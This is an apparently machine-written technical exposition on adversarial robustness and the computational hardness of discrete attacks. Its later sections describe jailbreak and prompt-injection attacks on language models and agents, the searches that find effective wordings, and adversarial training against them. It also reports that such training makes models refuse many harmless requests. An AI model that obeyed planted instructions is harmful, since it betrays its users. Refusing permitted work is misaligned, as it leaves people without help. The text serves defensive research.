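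Training also stays manageable if the loss is convex in the weights, as the logistic loss is. Convexity means that the loss at a mixture of two sets of weights is never above the same mixture of their losses. The loss under each fixed alteration is then convex in the weights, and so is the worst-case loss, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. Any set of weights that no small change can improve is therefore the best overall, even though the perturbation set is discrete.

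### Features that interact

Sorting fails when the damage of one flip depends on the others. In this example, the separate damages are still those in the table, but any two of the first three flips do 4 less damage together than they would separately, while flips 3 and 4 together do 7 more. Two flips are allowed. Sorting selects flips 1 and 2, which now lower the margin by only 3. The worst pair is flips 3 and 4, with a damage of $2-1+7=8$, even though flip 4 is the one flip that helps the classifier when made alone. An attacker who adds one flip at a time would start with flip 1, find that adding any other flip reduces the damage, and stop without changing the prediction.

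In a large model, such interactions can make finding a successful attack as hard as finding a clique, a group of people who are all friends with one another. Suppose a record has one yes-or-no field for each account in a social network, and all the answers are "no". The model's margin falls by 1 for every pair of friends whose fields both say "yes". With $k$ flips, an attacker can lower the margin by $k(k-1)/2$ only by choosing $k$ accounts that form a clique. If the margin starts just below that number, the attack succeeds exactly when such a clique exists. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

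This model is a small neural network. Many networks use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0)$. When the answers $x_f$ and $x_g$ are each 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_f+x_g-1)$ is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so one such unit for each friendship is enough to build the model.

Decision trees have another kind of interaction. A one-step change at the first branch can send a record down a different path, where different questions matter. Justin and colleagues describe the resulting count of correct predictions as highly nonlinear and discontinuous, because it stays the same through many alterations and then jumps. Choosing the best tree is already NP-hard (explained below) on unaltered data, and the outer problem inherits that difficulty. Neural networks also lack the convexity that helped the linear classifier, so training can stop at parameters that no small change improves, even when much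 better ones exist.

### Why duality fails

The conversion of a min-max problem into a single minimisation by duality is exact for the linear classifier with at most $k$ flips, which is the exception that Bertsimas and Sim described. Let $z_f$ be 1 if the attacker flips feature $f$ and 0 if not, and allow fractions in between:

$$\max_{z}\Big\{\sum_f a_f z_f:\ \sum_f z_f\le k,\ 0\le z_f\le1\Big\}=\min_{t,s\ge0}\Big\{kt+\sum_f s_f:\ t+s_f\ge a_f\ \text{for every } f\Big\}.$$

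In the example with $k=2$, both sides are 7, and the right side reaches this value at $t=2$ and $s=(2,1,0,0)$.

Prices are enough to spoil the equality. Suppose an attacker can alter two entries, each at a cost of 2, and has a budget of 3. Only one alteration is affordable. Under Model A the two alterations would add 5 and 4 to the loss, and under Model B they would add 6 and 0. If fractions are allowed, the attacker can make one and a half alterations:

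| | True worst increase in loss | Worst increase with fractions, equal to the dual value |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 7 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 |

Model A is more robust than Model B, but a trainer who minimises the dual value selects Model B. The error in the dual value differs between models, so subtracting a constant cannot correct it.

A tighter remedy is the convex hull, the smallest set that contains every permitted change and every mixture of them. In this example it adds the rule $z_1+z_2\le1$, which closes the gap for both models. But a large perturbation set may need a huge number of these rules, and finding them can be as hard as solving the original problem.

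Training against the hull can be too cautious even when the hull is described exactly. Suppose a person who is at risk may answer "shelter", $(1,0,0)$, or "street", $(0,0,1)$, but not "car". A tree first tests whether the "shelter" entry exceeds 0.5, then whether the "street" entry does, and flags the person if either does. It doesn't flag anyone else, since they must sleep in a car. The tree is therefore right on both answers this person can give. But the hull also contains $(0.5,0,0.5)$, which fails both tests, so the tree doesn't flag it. Training against the hull would count this person as misclassified and might reject the tree.

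Replacing the discrete set with its convex hull doesn't change the worst-case loss if the loss is convex in the alteration, because a convex function reaches its maximum over the hull at one of the original points. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in the alteration, but the error count of a tree is not, and the loss of a neural network generally isn't. Justin and colleagues note that exact methods for discrete sets therefore often alternate between finding the worst case for a candidate model and improving the candidate, and that the first step typically requires solving a computationally demanding mixed-integer problem.

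### Attacking a network and training a robust one

Complexity theory makes these difficulties precise. An algorithm is considered fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

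Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that attacking a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, for a given network $f$, input $x$ and radius $\epsilon$, whether

$$\text{there exists } x' \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ such that } f(x')\ne f(x).$$

They assume that every input fits into a fixed number of bits, so there are finitely many inputs. The problem is in NP because we can verify a successful alteration by measuring its distance from $x$ and running the network on it.

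Marro and Lombardi show that the problem is NP-hard by turning logical formulas into networks. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from three-term clauses can be made true. ReLU units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can evaluate any such formula. Every entry of the original input is ½, and the attacker may change each one to any value between 0 and 1. Entries above ½ stand for "true" and the rest for "false". The network outputs 0 on the original input, and on every other input it outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. An attack therefore exists exactly when the formula can be made true, so a fast algorithm that could attack every network would also solve 3-SAT.

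Robust training adds a second layer. The trainer needs to know whether

$$\text{there exists } \theta \text{ such that for all } x' \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x:\ f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x).$$

Marro and Lombardi use the same construction but divide the formula's variables between the trainer, who sets some of them as parameters, and the attacker, who sets the others through the input. The trainer succeeds if the formula stays false whatever the attacker does.

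Two small formulas, each with one trainer variable $\theta$ and one attacker variable $v$, show the difference. In $(\theta\lor v)\land(\theta\lor\lnot v)$, setting $\theta$ to false is robust because the attacker would need $v$ to be both true and false to satisfy the formula. In $(\theta\lor v)\land(\lnot\theta\lor\lnot v)$, the attacker always wins by making $v$ the opposite of $\theta$. Neither value of $v$ works against both choices of $\theta$, so a trainer who has seen only one attack might wrongly believe that the other choice is safe. With 50 variables on each side, there are $2^{50}$ choices of parameters, and checking any one of them is itself a satisfiability problem.

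Even for a single input, finding robust parameters is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP problem in one step. Most theorists conjecture that this class is strictly larger than NP. If they are right, even a program that found every attack instantly would not make robust training fast in general. A trainer who has found robust parameters has no short proof that they are robust, because confirming that no attack exists on a given input is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which "no" answers have short proofs.

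These results concern the worst case, since Marro and Lombardi choose networks that encode difficult formulas without considering how likely such networks are to arise from real data. The result on training also depends on a rule that limits the parameters to 0 and 1 and fixes the rest of the network. In an ordinary network, robustness on one input is trivial, because setting all the weights to zero gives every input the same label. The practical difficulty comes from having to be accurate on many records at once, which the theorem does not require.

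Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between the two problems helps explain why researchers keep breaking published defences. This is plausible because formulas with both "there exists" and "for all" are also much harder for solvers in practice than plain satisfiability problems. But they also list other advantages for the attacker, who can study the finished model and concentrate on one input, while a defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. These advantages alone would produce much the same record of broken defences.

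The gap also applies only to defences built in during training. Marro and Lombardi describe an alternative, Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on every incoming input and flags it if any input within distance $\epsilon$ has a different label. If an attacker changes the label by moving $x$ to $x'$ within that distance, then $x$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x'$ and has a different label, so the check flags $x'$. Evading the check with a larger alteration is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, so the attacker now has the harder problem. However, the check also flags unaltered inputs near a decision boundary, and each check is an NP-hard problem. The argument also requires symmetric distances. If people can change an answer from no to yes but not back, the check has to search for the records from which $x'$ could have come.

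### Hardness and running time

None of this proves that finding the worst alteration takes exponential time, because NP-hardness only describes how hard a problem is relative to other problems. If P equals NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, then polynomial-time algorithms exist both for attacking networks and for finding robust parameters. Whether P equals NP was still unknown in December 2026, and Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

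Researchers used to bridge the gap with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it held that for some constant $c>0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated algorithm whose running time, for $m$ brackets, is

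$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so no constant $c$ can work. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies' results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This removes an argument that would have applied directly to the clique example. If the hypothesis had been true, no algorithm could find a clique of $k$ accounts among $d$ in substantially fewer than $d^k$ steps, so trying every set of $k$ flips would have been close to the best possible attack. It may still be close to the best, since Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

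The new algorithm does not make the inner problem easier in practice. It applies to 3-SAT and its relatives, and translating another problem into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of variables. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs and 10,000 units has only about a million possible input combinations, but translating it directly into a formula takes at least 10,000 variables, one for each unit. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and brackets, which is far more than any computer can store. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical SAT solvers.

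Practical solvers often do well on NP-hard problems. When Marro and Lombardi ran an exact attack on small image classifiers with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, the solver found the provably nearest adversarial example for all but about 12% of the handwritten digits and 16% of the colour photographs. Heuristic attacks came within a few per cent of the exact distance on average.

### Attacks that are easy on typical records

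A defender cannot always rely on a model's weak points being too hard for an attacker with limited computing power to find. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, show this for a large family of problems, in which the $n$ entries of a record are independent (a product distribution) and the classifier is wrong on some constant share of records, such as one in a thousand. A polynomial-time attack can then cause the classifier to get almost every record wrong by changing on the order of $\sqrt n$ entries.

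This is because in such distributions almost every record lies close to any set of records that is not extremely rare. Suppose a record has 10,000 independent yes-or-no answers, each equally likely, and a classifier is wrong only on records with more than 5,100 yeses, which are about 2% of them. A typical record has about 5,000 yeses, so changing about 100 noes to yeses, or 1% of the entries, is enough to make the classifier wrong. Earlier work had proved that such small changes exist even when the errors follow no simple pattern. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed how to find them quickly by adapting an attack on coin-tossing protocols, in which a cheat biases the outcome by changing only a few tosses.

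The attacker must be able to query the classifier and the true labels, and to draw new records from the distribution, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. An alteration succeeds only if the classifier gets the altered record's true label wrong, so the result does not depend on alterations that change the true label.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack is consistent with NP-completeness because it only has to succeed on most records, with a limit that grows with the length of the record. An algorithm for the NP-complete problem has to find an attack within an exact limit, on every network and input for which one exists. The theorem's guarantee is weak for short forms. With 20 fields, $\sqrt n$ is about 4.5, more than a fifth of the form, and the theorem allows a constant factor as well. It also assumes that fields are independent, which survey answers rarely are. When fields are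 dependent, computational hardness can sometimes protect a classifier. Marro and Lombardi cite 2020 work by Garg and colleagues in which every input must carry a valid cryptographic signature, which an attacker with limited computing power cannot forge for an altered record.

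## How does adversarial training search for discrete attacks, and what does it miss?

Finding the worst alteration exactly can take a long time, and training has to repeat the search whenever the model changes. Adversarial training therefore uses a heuristic search, which often finds a damaging alteration quickly but cannot show that no worse one exists.

### The training loop

The trainer takes a batch of records and searches each record's perturbation set $U_i$ for an alteration $\hat u_i$ on which the current model has a high loss. The trainer then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the altered records, and starts again with the next batch. Including the original records in the loss helps to keep the model accurate on unaltered data:

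$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\Big[(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\kappa\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\hat u_i),y_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\kappa$ is the weight of the altered records. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) used $\kappa=\tfrac12$ to train text classifiers against up to three typos or synonym replacements.

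If $\hat u_i$ is strictly worse than every other alteration, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss on that altered record, so the update is a step towards solving the min-max problem. If the search returns a milder alteration, the update lowers the loss on that alteration instead, and the worst-case loss may not fall.

The linear classifier from the sorting example shows why the search has to be repeated. Its weights are 4, −3, 2 and 1, with $b=-1$. The worst two flips change the at-risk person's answers from yes, no, yes, no to no, yes, yes, no, giving a margin of −2. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, an update with step size 1 adds $1/(1+e^{m})\approx0.88$ to $b$ and to the weights of the two questions answered yes on the altered form. This raises the margin on that form to 0.64, so the prediction is now right. But changing the first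 and third answers is now the worst attack, giving a form with only noes and a margin of −0.12. A second update, on that form, raises $b$ to 0.41, and then no two flips can make the prediction wrong. However, the model now flags anyone who answers no to everything, so training on records of people who are not at risk would lower $b$ again.

Searching once and reusing the results takes less computation than searching repeatedly. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, altered 20% of the training texts for each of six classifiers, added the altered copies to the training data with their correct labels, and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy under attack rose for all six, for example from 16.5% to 32.7% for a fake-news detector, and accuracy on unaltered texts changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.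 Still, the best of the six classified only 54.2% of the attacked texts correctly after retraining.

Random alterations take even less computation, and they may be enough to handle a distribution shift. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on random synonyms, typos and inserted or deleted words noticeably improves robustness to natural variation. Against an attacker, random changes are a poor substitute for a search. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) studied software that infers a text transformation from a few examples, as a spreadsheet does when it completes a column. On eight deliberately fragile tasks, one well-chosen change to an example always made the inferred program wrong, while random typos did so in 10.3% of trials.

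### Ways of searching

Greedy search makes one change at a time, each time choosing the one that does the most damage at that point. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-stage shortcut. It first blanks out each word in turn and ranks the positions by how much the prediction worsens. It then goes through the top $k$ positions and replaces the word in each with the most damaging one from a fixed dictionary. For a text of $d$ words and a dictionary of $W$ words, this takes about $d+kW$ evaluations of the model.

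Film reviews in Yang and colleagues' data average about 326 words, and the dictionary has 500. Changing five words in a review therefore takes about 2,800 evaluations, compared with roughly $10^{24}$ for trying every combination. That is fast for one review, but a single pass through the 25,000 training reviews would need about 70 million evaluations. Yang and colleagues also trained a second network to propose the changes directly. It needs far fewer evaluations of the model under attack, but its proposals succeed less often.

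Gradients offer another way to save evaluations. A text network represents each word by an embedding, a vector of numbers, and the loss $L$ varies smoothly with those numbers even though the words themselves are discrete. If $v_i$ is the embedding of the current word and $v'$ that of a possible substitute, then

$$\text{change in loss}\ \approx\ \nabla_{v_i}L\cdot(v'-v_i).$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every position, so an attacker can estimate the effect of every substitution at once. Huang and colleagues used HotFlip, a method of this kind, in their training loop. The estimate is reliable only for small changes to the embeddings, but the embeddings of two synonyms can be far apart.

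Lei and colleagues combined the two ideas in an attack that uses the gradient only to select the five most sensitive words, then tries combinations of actual replacements for them and keeps the best. They compared the three methods on a convolutional network that detects fake news, allowing changes to up to 20% of the words. The gradient estimate alone succeeded on 12.8% of texts, greedy search on 28.4% and the combination on 45.4%. The combination took about a fifth as long as greedy search. Part of its advantage comes from the test setup, because the network switched off a random 5% of its units even while making predictions, and this noise can hide the effect of changing one word more easily than that of changing five.

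Beam search keeps several partial alterations. At each step it extends all of them by one change and keeps the $w$ most damaging results, so greedy search is the case $w=1$. Evolutionary search keeps a population of complete alterations, combines and randomly modifies them, and discards the least damaging. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on models whose gradients the attacker can't compute. Both methods can recover from a bad first choice, but they need more model evaluations than greedy search.

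### Continuous steps and rounding

A different approach treats the discrete entries as continuous, follows the gradient in small steps and rounds the result to the nearest permitted value, but rounding can undo the attack. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 image-attack tools in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most of the tools calculate with real numbers. Rounding the altered images to valid values made 14 of the 20 tools lose some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The success rate of one well-known attack fell from 100% to 10%.

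Attacks that aim for the smallest possible change are especially likely to fail after rounding, because they stop just past the point where the prediction flips, and a small rounding error can move the image back across it. In a demonstration with 100 images, the exact solver MIPVerify found alterations that flipped the prediction for 42, but none of them still worked after rounding. Tools that changed brightness in whole steps from the start lost no attacks to rounding.

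Rounding errors are much smaller for pixel brightness, which has 256 closely spaced levels, than for categories. A search that ends at "60% shelter, 40% street" has to round to one or the other, and the model may classify both resulting records correctly. Training on the rounded record may then teach the model little, while training on the unrounded one would teach it to withstand an input that cannot occur.

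### When greedy search has a guarantee

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, even for some classifiers whose output is a convex function of the input. They also identify a condition under which greedy search is provably good. Let $F(S)$ be the largest damage that an attacker can do by changing only positions in the set $S$. This never falls when $S$ grows, because the attacker can leave the extra positions alone. The function is submodular if a further position adds less, or at least no more, to a larger set than to a smaller one:

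$$F(X\cup\{j\})-F(X)\ \ge\ F(Y\cup\{j\})-F(Y)\qquad\text{whenever } X\subseteq Y \text{ and } j\notin Y.$$

In other words, the returns diminish. Suppose the best set of $m$ positions does damage $F^*$, and greedy search has reached damage $F_t$ after $t$ steps. Adding all $m$ of the best positions now would raise the damage to at least $F^*$. By submodularity, their separate contributions add up to at least $F^*-F_t$, so one of them must contribute at least $(F^*-F_t)/m$. Greedy search picks a position that is at least as good. Each step therefore closes at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap, and after $m$ steps

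$$F^*-F_m\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^m F^*\ \le\ \frac{F^*}{e},\qquad\text{so}\qquad F_m\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)F^*\ \approx\ 0.63\,F^*.$$

The guarantee sets a minimum for the damage greedy search does, but greedy search can still miss an alteration that changes the prediction. If a record has a margin of 5 and the worst alteration does damage of 5.5, greedy search may stop at 3.5 and leave the prediction intact. When damage is submodular, a failed greedy attack can also prove that a record is robust. If greedy search does damage of only 3, the worst alteration does at most $3/0.63\approx4.8$, so no permitted alteration can overturn a margin of 5.

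Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of text network. The first is a convolutional network, which slides a set of filters along the text and keeps each filter's strongest response. Returns diminish because a second passage adds little once one has triggered a filter strongly. The proof requires that the filter windows don't overlap, that the output weights are not negative, and that the attacker considers only replacements that raise the filters' responses. The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a memory. For this network, the memory must be a single number, certain weights must be positive, and the activation function must be concave (flattening out as its input grows).

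The guarantee explains why greedy search can work well, but few networks used in practice meet its conditions. The commonly used ReLU function is convex, so it fails the requirement for recurrent networks. The theorem also does not apply to the recurrent network with 512 memory units that Lei and colleagues attacked in their own experiments.

### Two flips that only work together

Submodularity fails when two changes do more damage together than separately. Take a model with three yes-or-no features, all starting at 0, whose prediction is right as long as the score

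$$s(x)=2-0.5\,x_3-3\,x_1x_2$$

is positive. The attacker may flip two features.

| Features flipped | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| $x_1$ | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 2 |
| $x_3$ | 1.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | −1 |

Greedy search flips $x_3$ first, since no other single flip lowers the score. After that, flipping $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone doesn't change the score, so the search stops at 1.5 and the prediction appears safe. But flipping both $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives −1, which makes the prediction wrong. Greedy search finds damage of 0.5 when the worst is 3, or about 17% of the worst case, whereas it would reach at least 63% if the damage were submodular. Ranking the features by gradient fails in the same way, because the slope at the starting point is −0.5 for $x_3$ and zero for the other two.

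Training on the results of this search would reduce the effect of $x_3$ to zero. Greedy search would then find no damage, so the model would appear fully robust, but its score under the worst alteration would still be −1.

Beam search with a width of 2 solves this example, because it keeps $x_1$ or $x_2$ as a second candidate after the first step. But if ten features had the same small effect as $x_3$, the beam would need a width of at least 11. Searching over fractional values can help. At $x_1=x_2=0.2$ the slope is −0.6 for both features, steeper than for $x_3$, so a continuous search that starts there moves towards the damaging pair.

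Si and Zhang measured this kind of failure. In some of their tasks, the software would infer a wrong program only if at least two examples changed, so no single change had any effect that a greedy search could follow. With a budget of two changes, an exact search over a limited pool of replacements succeeded on these tasks, and greedy search found nothing. Beam search with a width of 32 found the same attacks as the exact search. Si and Zhang warn that a test with only greedy attacks can lead to the false conclusion that a task is robust. (Their attacker alters the examples from which a program is inferred, and not the records it later processes, but the search problem is the same.)

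A heuristic attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage, and the accuracy it leaves is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Certificates, which prove that no permitted alteration works on a given record, bound it from the other side:

$$\text{share of records with a certificate}\ \le\ \text{worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under a heuristic attack}.$$

The two bounds can be far apart. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) attacked a text classifier built on Mamba, a type of network that reads text in sequence, by substituting synonyms. A greedy search followed by a beam search reduced its accuracy to about 50% on 100 documents. In a further test on 200 documents, an evolutionary search broke none of the documents that had survived the greedy phase. But the searches may have missed the same attacks, and the certificates covered none of the documents,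 so the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 50%.

When the set of allowed changes is small enough, an exhaustive check shows whether any of them fools the model. Huang and colleagues give the example of the sentence "you've seen them a million times". If up to three letters can change into neighbouring letters on the keyboard, there are 2,951 altered versions, and a computer can try them all. One of their main findings is that adversarial training does poorly under exhaustive checks, and they warn that good results against a heuristic attack may create a false sense of security.

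### How close heuristics come to the worst case

On images, heuristic attacks can come close to the exact minimum distance. Marro and Lombardi attacked their small image networks exactly, using MIPVerify, and also with seven heuristics, including one that adds random noise. For each image, they compared the exact minimum with the distance to the nearest successful alteration found by any of the heuristics. The heuristics overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average, depending on the image collection and the settings. The error was also predictable, since a straight line fitted to the heuristic distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact ones. A faster version of the seven attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer and did about as well as a slower version. The slower version and the exact solver together took about 45,000 processor-core hours on a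 cluster.

This is good evidence that a failed heuristic attack is informative for networks like these, but it may not carry over to discrete data. Most of the seven attacks follow the slope of the loss through continuous pixel values, and there are no continuous values between two categories. Errors on discrete data also come in whole steps. If the smallest successful attack changes two fields, a heuristic that finds no two-field attack must change at least three, which overestimates the distance by at least 50%. Marro and Lombardi's averages also exclude images for which the solver did not prove an optimum, and the heuristics may have done worse on those.

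Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, made a similar comparison on discrete data. They measured how many changes an automated Twitter account needs before it is classified as human. They represented the possible accounts as a graph in which each link is one permitted change, such as moving the number of replies up or down one level on a 20-level scale. The smallest successful attack is then the shortest path to an account that the classifier gets wrong.

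The search method A* found the minimum-cost attack. At each step, it explored the version of the account with the lowest sum of two numbers: the cost so far and a lower bound on the remaining cost. The bound came from the continuous version of the problem, whose solution has a simple formula when the classifier is linear. For the 41 accounts that the classifier had identified as automated, the minimum-cost attack took 2.2 changes on average. Multiplying the lower bound by 5 made the search about a thousand times faster. This guarantees only that an attack's cost is at most five times the minimum, but every attack found this way still had the minimum cost. A search in random order found attacks with up to 11 times the minimum cost.

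So a well-guided heuristic can also work very well on discrete data. However, the main classifier was linear, so changes did not interact and attacks were easy to find. Kulynych and colleagues also got optimal results on one nonlinear classifier, but it was small enough to check by exhaustive search. They also found that continuous distance erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating robustness. The true minimum cost was up to 26 times the continuous distance, because the continuous version includes accounts that cannot exist.

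### Language models

Much current work on adversarial training concerns large language models. A developer trains such a model to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker rewords a request or adds text to it so that the model complies. The output is free text, so there is no single wrong label to guard against. *MixAT* (2025) describes a widely used loss with three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x)}_{\text{avoid the harmful answer}}\ \underbrace{-\ \mathbb{E}\,\log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat x)}_{\text{give the safe answer}}\ \underbrace{-\ \mathbb{E}\,\log P_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{stay useful}}$$

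Here $\hat x$ is the altered request, $\hat y$ is a harmful answer and $y_s$ is a safe one. An ordinary request and its answer are $x$ and $y$. The inner problem is to find the $\hat x$ that makes $\hat y$ most probable.

Discrete training searches for attacks made of actual text. One method, R2D2, repeatedly optimises strings of tokens that it appends to requests. Training a model with seven billion parameters this way took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. Continuous training avoids this search. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that continuous training adds a small vector to each token's embedding and uses gradient steps to find the most damaging vectors, as is done with the pixels of an image.

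Most of the altered embeddings correspond to no text. A small ball around the embeddings of a request may contain no other request, and a reworded version can lie far outside it. Because the ball need not include the real alterations, searching it is not a relaxation of the discrete problem. Robustness within the ball therefore does not guarantee robustness to real attacks, though it may help in practice.

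MixAT combines the two. In half of the training batches, it rewords a request and then searches for damaging continuous changes around the reworded version. In the other half, it searches around the original request. The table below is for Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The second column gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several kinds of attack succeeded. The third gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests were chosen because an overcautious model might refuse them.

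| Alterations used in training | Some attack succeeded | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| Added token strings (R2D2) | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Rewordings | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Embeddings | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Rewordings and embeddings (MixAT) | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT and added token strings | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

The test used only 40 requests, so 15% is six requests and small differences mean little, but the mixture's advantage is too large to be due to chance. It also appeared on three other models. MixAT cost less than training on embeddings alone, mainly because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took longer.

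Each of the two purely discrete methods left its model vulnerable to the other's attacks. No token-string attack succeeded against the model trained on token strings, but 65% of the rewordings did. Against the model trained on rewordings, 2.5% of rewordings and 55% of token strings succeeded. This fits the statement in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that rank documents or grade answers, where training against word substitutions or changed embeddings did not protect well against inserted content. Within one type of attack, protection can extend further than the training data. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites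 theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues, in which training against short added strings also protected against much longer ones. The length protected against grows as the square of the length used in training.

Adversarially trained models lose usefulness mainly by refusing harmless requests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all the Zephyr models in the table scored similarly, between 54% and 57%. But MixAT reduced the share of harmless requests that Meta's Llama3-8B answered from 98% to 40%, and the share that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from 98.8% to 47.2%.

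### Training against injected instructions

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. The developer wants the agent to continue the user's task as if the planted text were absent, so the right answer is easier to define than for harmful requests. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this using a search over actual text.

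The training loop uses 19,157 examples, each with a user's task, some data and a planted instruction. In each round, a separate language model proposes eight wordings of the instruction. The model being trained responds to all eight, and a third model scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the planted instruction. The search keeps the highest-scoring wording and uses the scores to guide the next round. After 30 rounds (240 attempts), the trainer updates the model on the best wording found.

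The update also needed a new loss. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, kept the model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the same injected text, which is the behaviour that the training is meant to remove. Chen and colleagues compare it with the undefended model's behaviour on the clean text instead. The aim is

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{injected}})\ \approx\ \pi_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

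where $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to each possible answer. The trainer can calculate the right-hand side because the clean text is the starting point of every example.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wordings | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Evolutionary search, up to 800 attempts | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
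| Tree search, up to 800 attempts | 100% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| Attacker trained for the purpose, 10 attempts | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |

The two defences look almost equally good when tested only on fixed wordings, but one of them fails most of the time against the three searches. Chen and colleagues did not use any of these searches in training, so the protection carries over to other ways of searching for the same kind of text. This is easier than withstanding a different kind of alteration, which the discrete methods in the MixAT comparison failed to do.

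The defended model averaged 47.5% on six tests of usefulness, compared with 46.9% for the undefended model. The defence probably avoids a trade-off partly because the system marks which text is untrusted, so the model doesn't have to classify requests as harmful or harmless. The result depends on those marks being right.

The search still takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about a minute of processor time per example, or roughly 320 hours for one pass through their data. Their training run took 288 hours of processor time (18 hours on 16 graphics processors), excluding the computation used by the proposing and scoring models, which they accessed through a commercial service. They also tried continuous changes to the embeddings, which were faster but not effective against injections.

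To avoid a new search, Chen and colleagues saved the wordings from this run and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The evolutionary attack then succeeded on 13.3% of examples, compared with 93.7% for the same model with Meta-SecAlign. In the MixAT experiments, however, generating all the altered requests in advance roughly doubled the attacks' success. The results may differ because MixAT's saved requests came from attacks on the undefended model, while those of Chen and colleagues came from attacks on a model that was becoming more robust during the search. In a test with agents that use software tools, attacks with up to 800 attempts per task still succeeded against the larger model on seven of 80 tasks, and a stronger search could succeed on more.

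## How can the min-max problem be solved exactly?

An exact method has to find the best model for the worst case and prove that no other model does better, even when the perturbation set is far too large to list. Most exact methods begin by rewriting the min-max problem as a single minimisation with many constraints. A new variable $r$ stands for an upper limit on the total loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,r}\ r\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+u_i),\,y_i\big)\ \le\ r\quad\text{for every } u\in\mathcal{U}.$$

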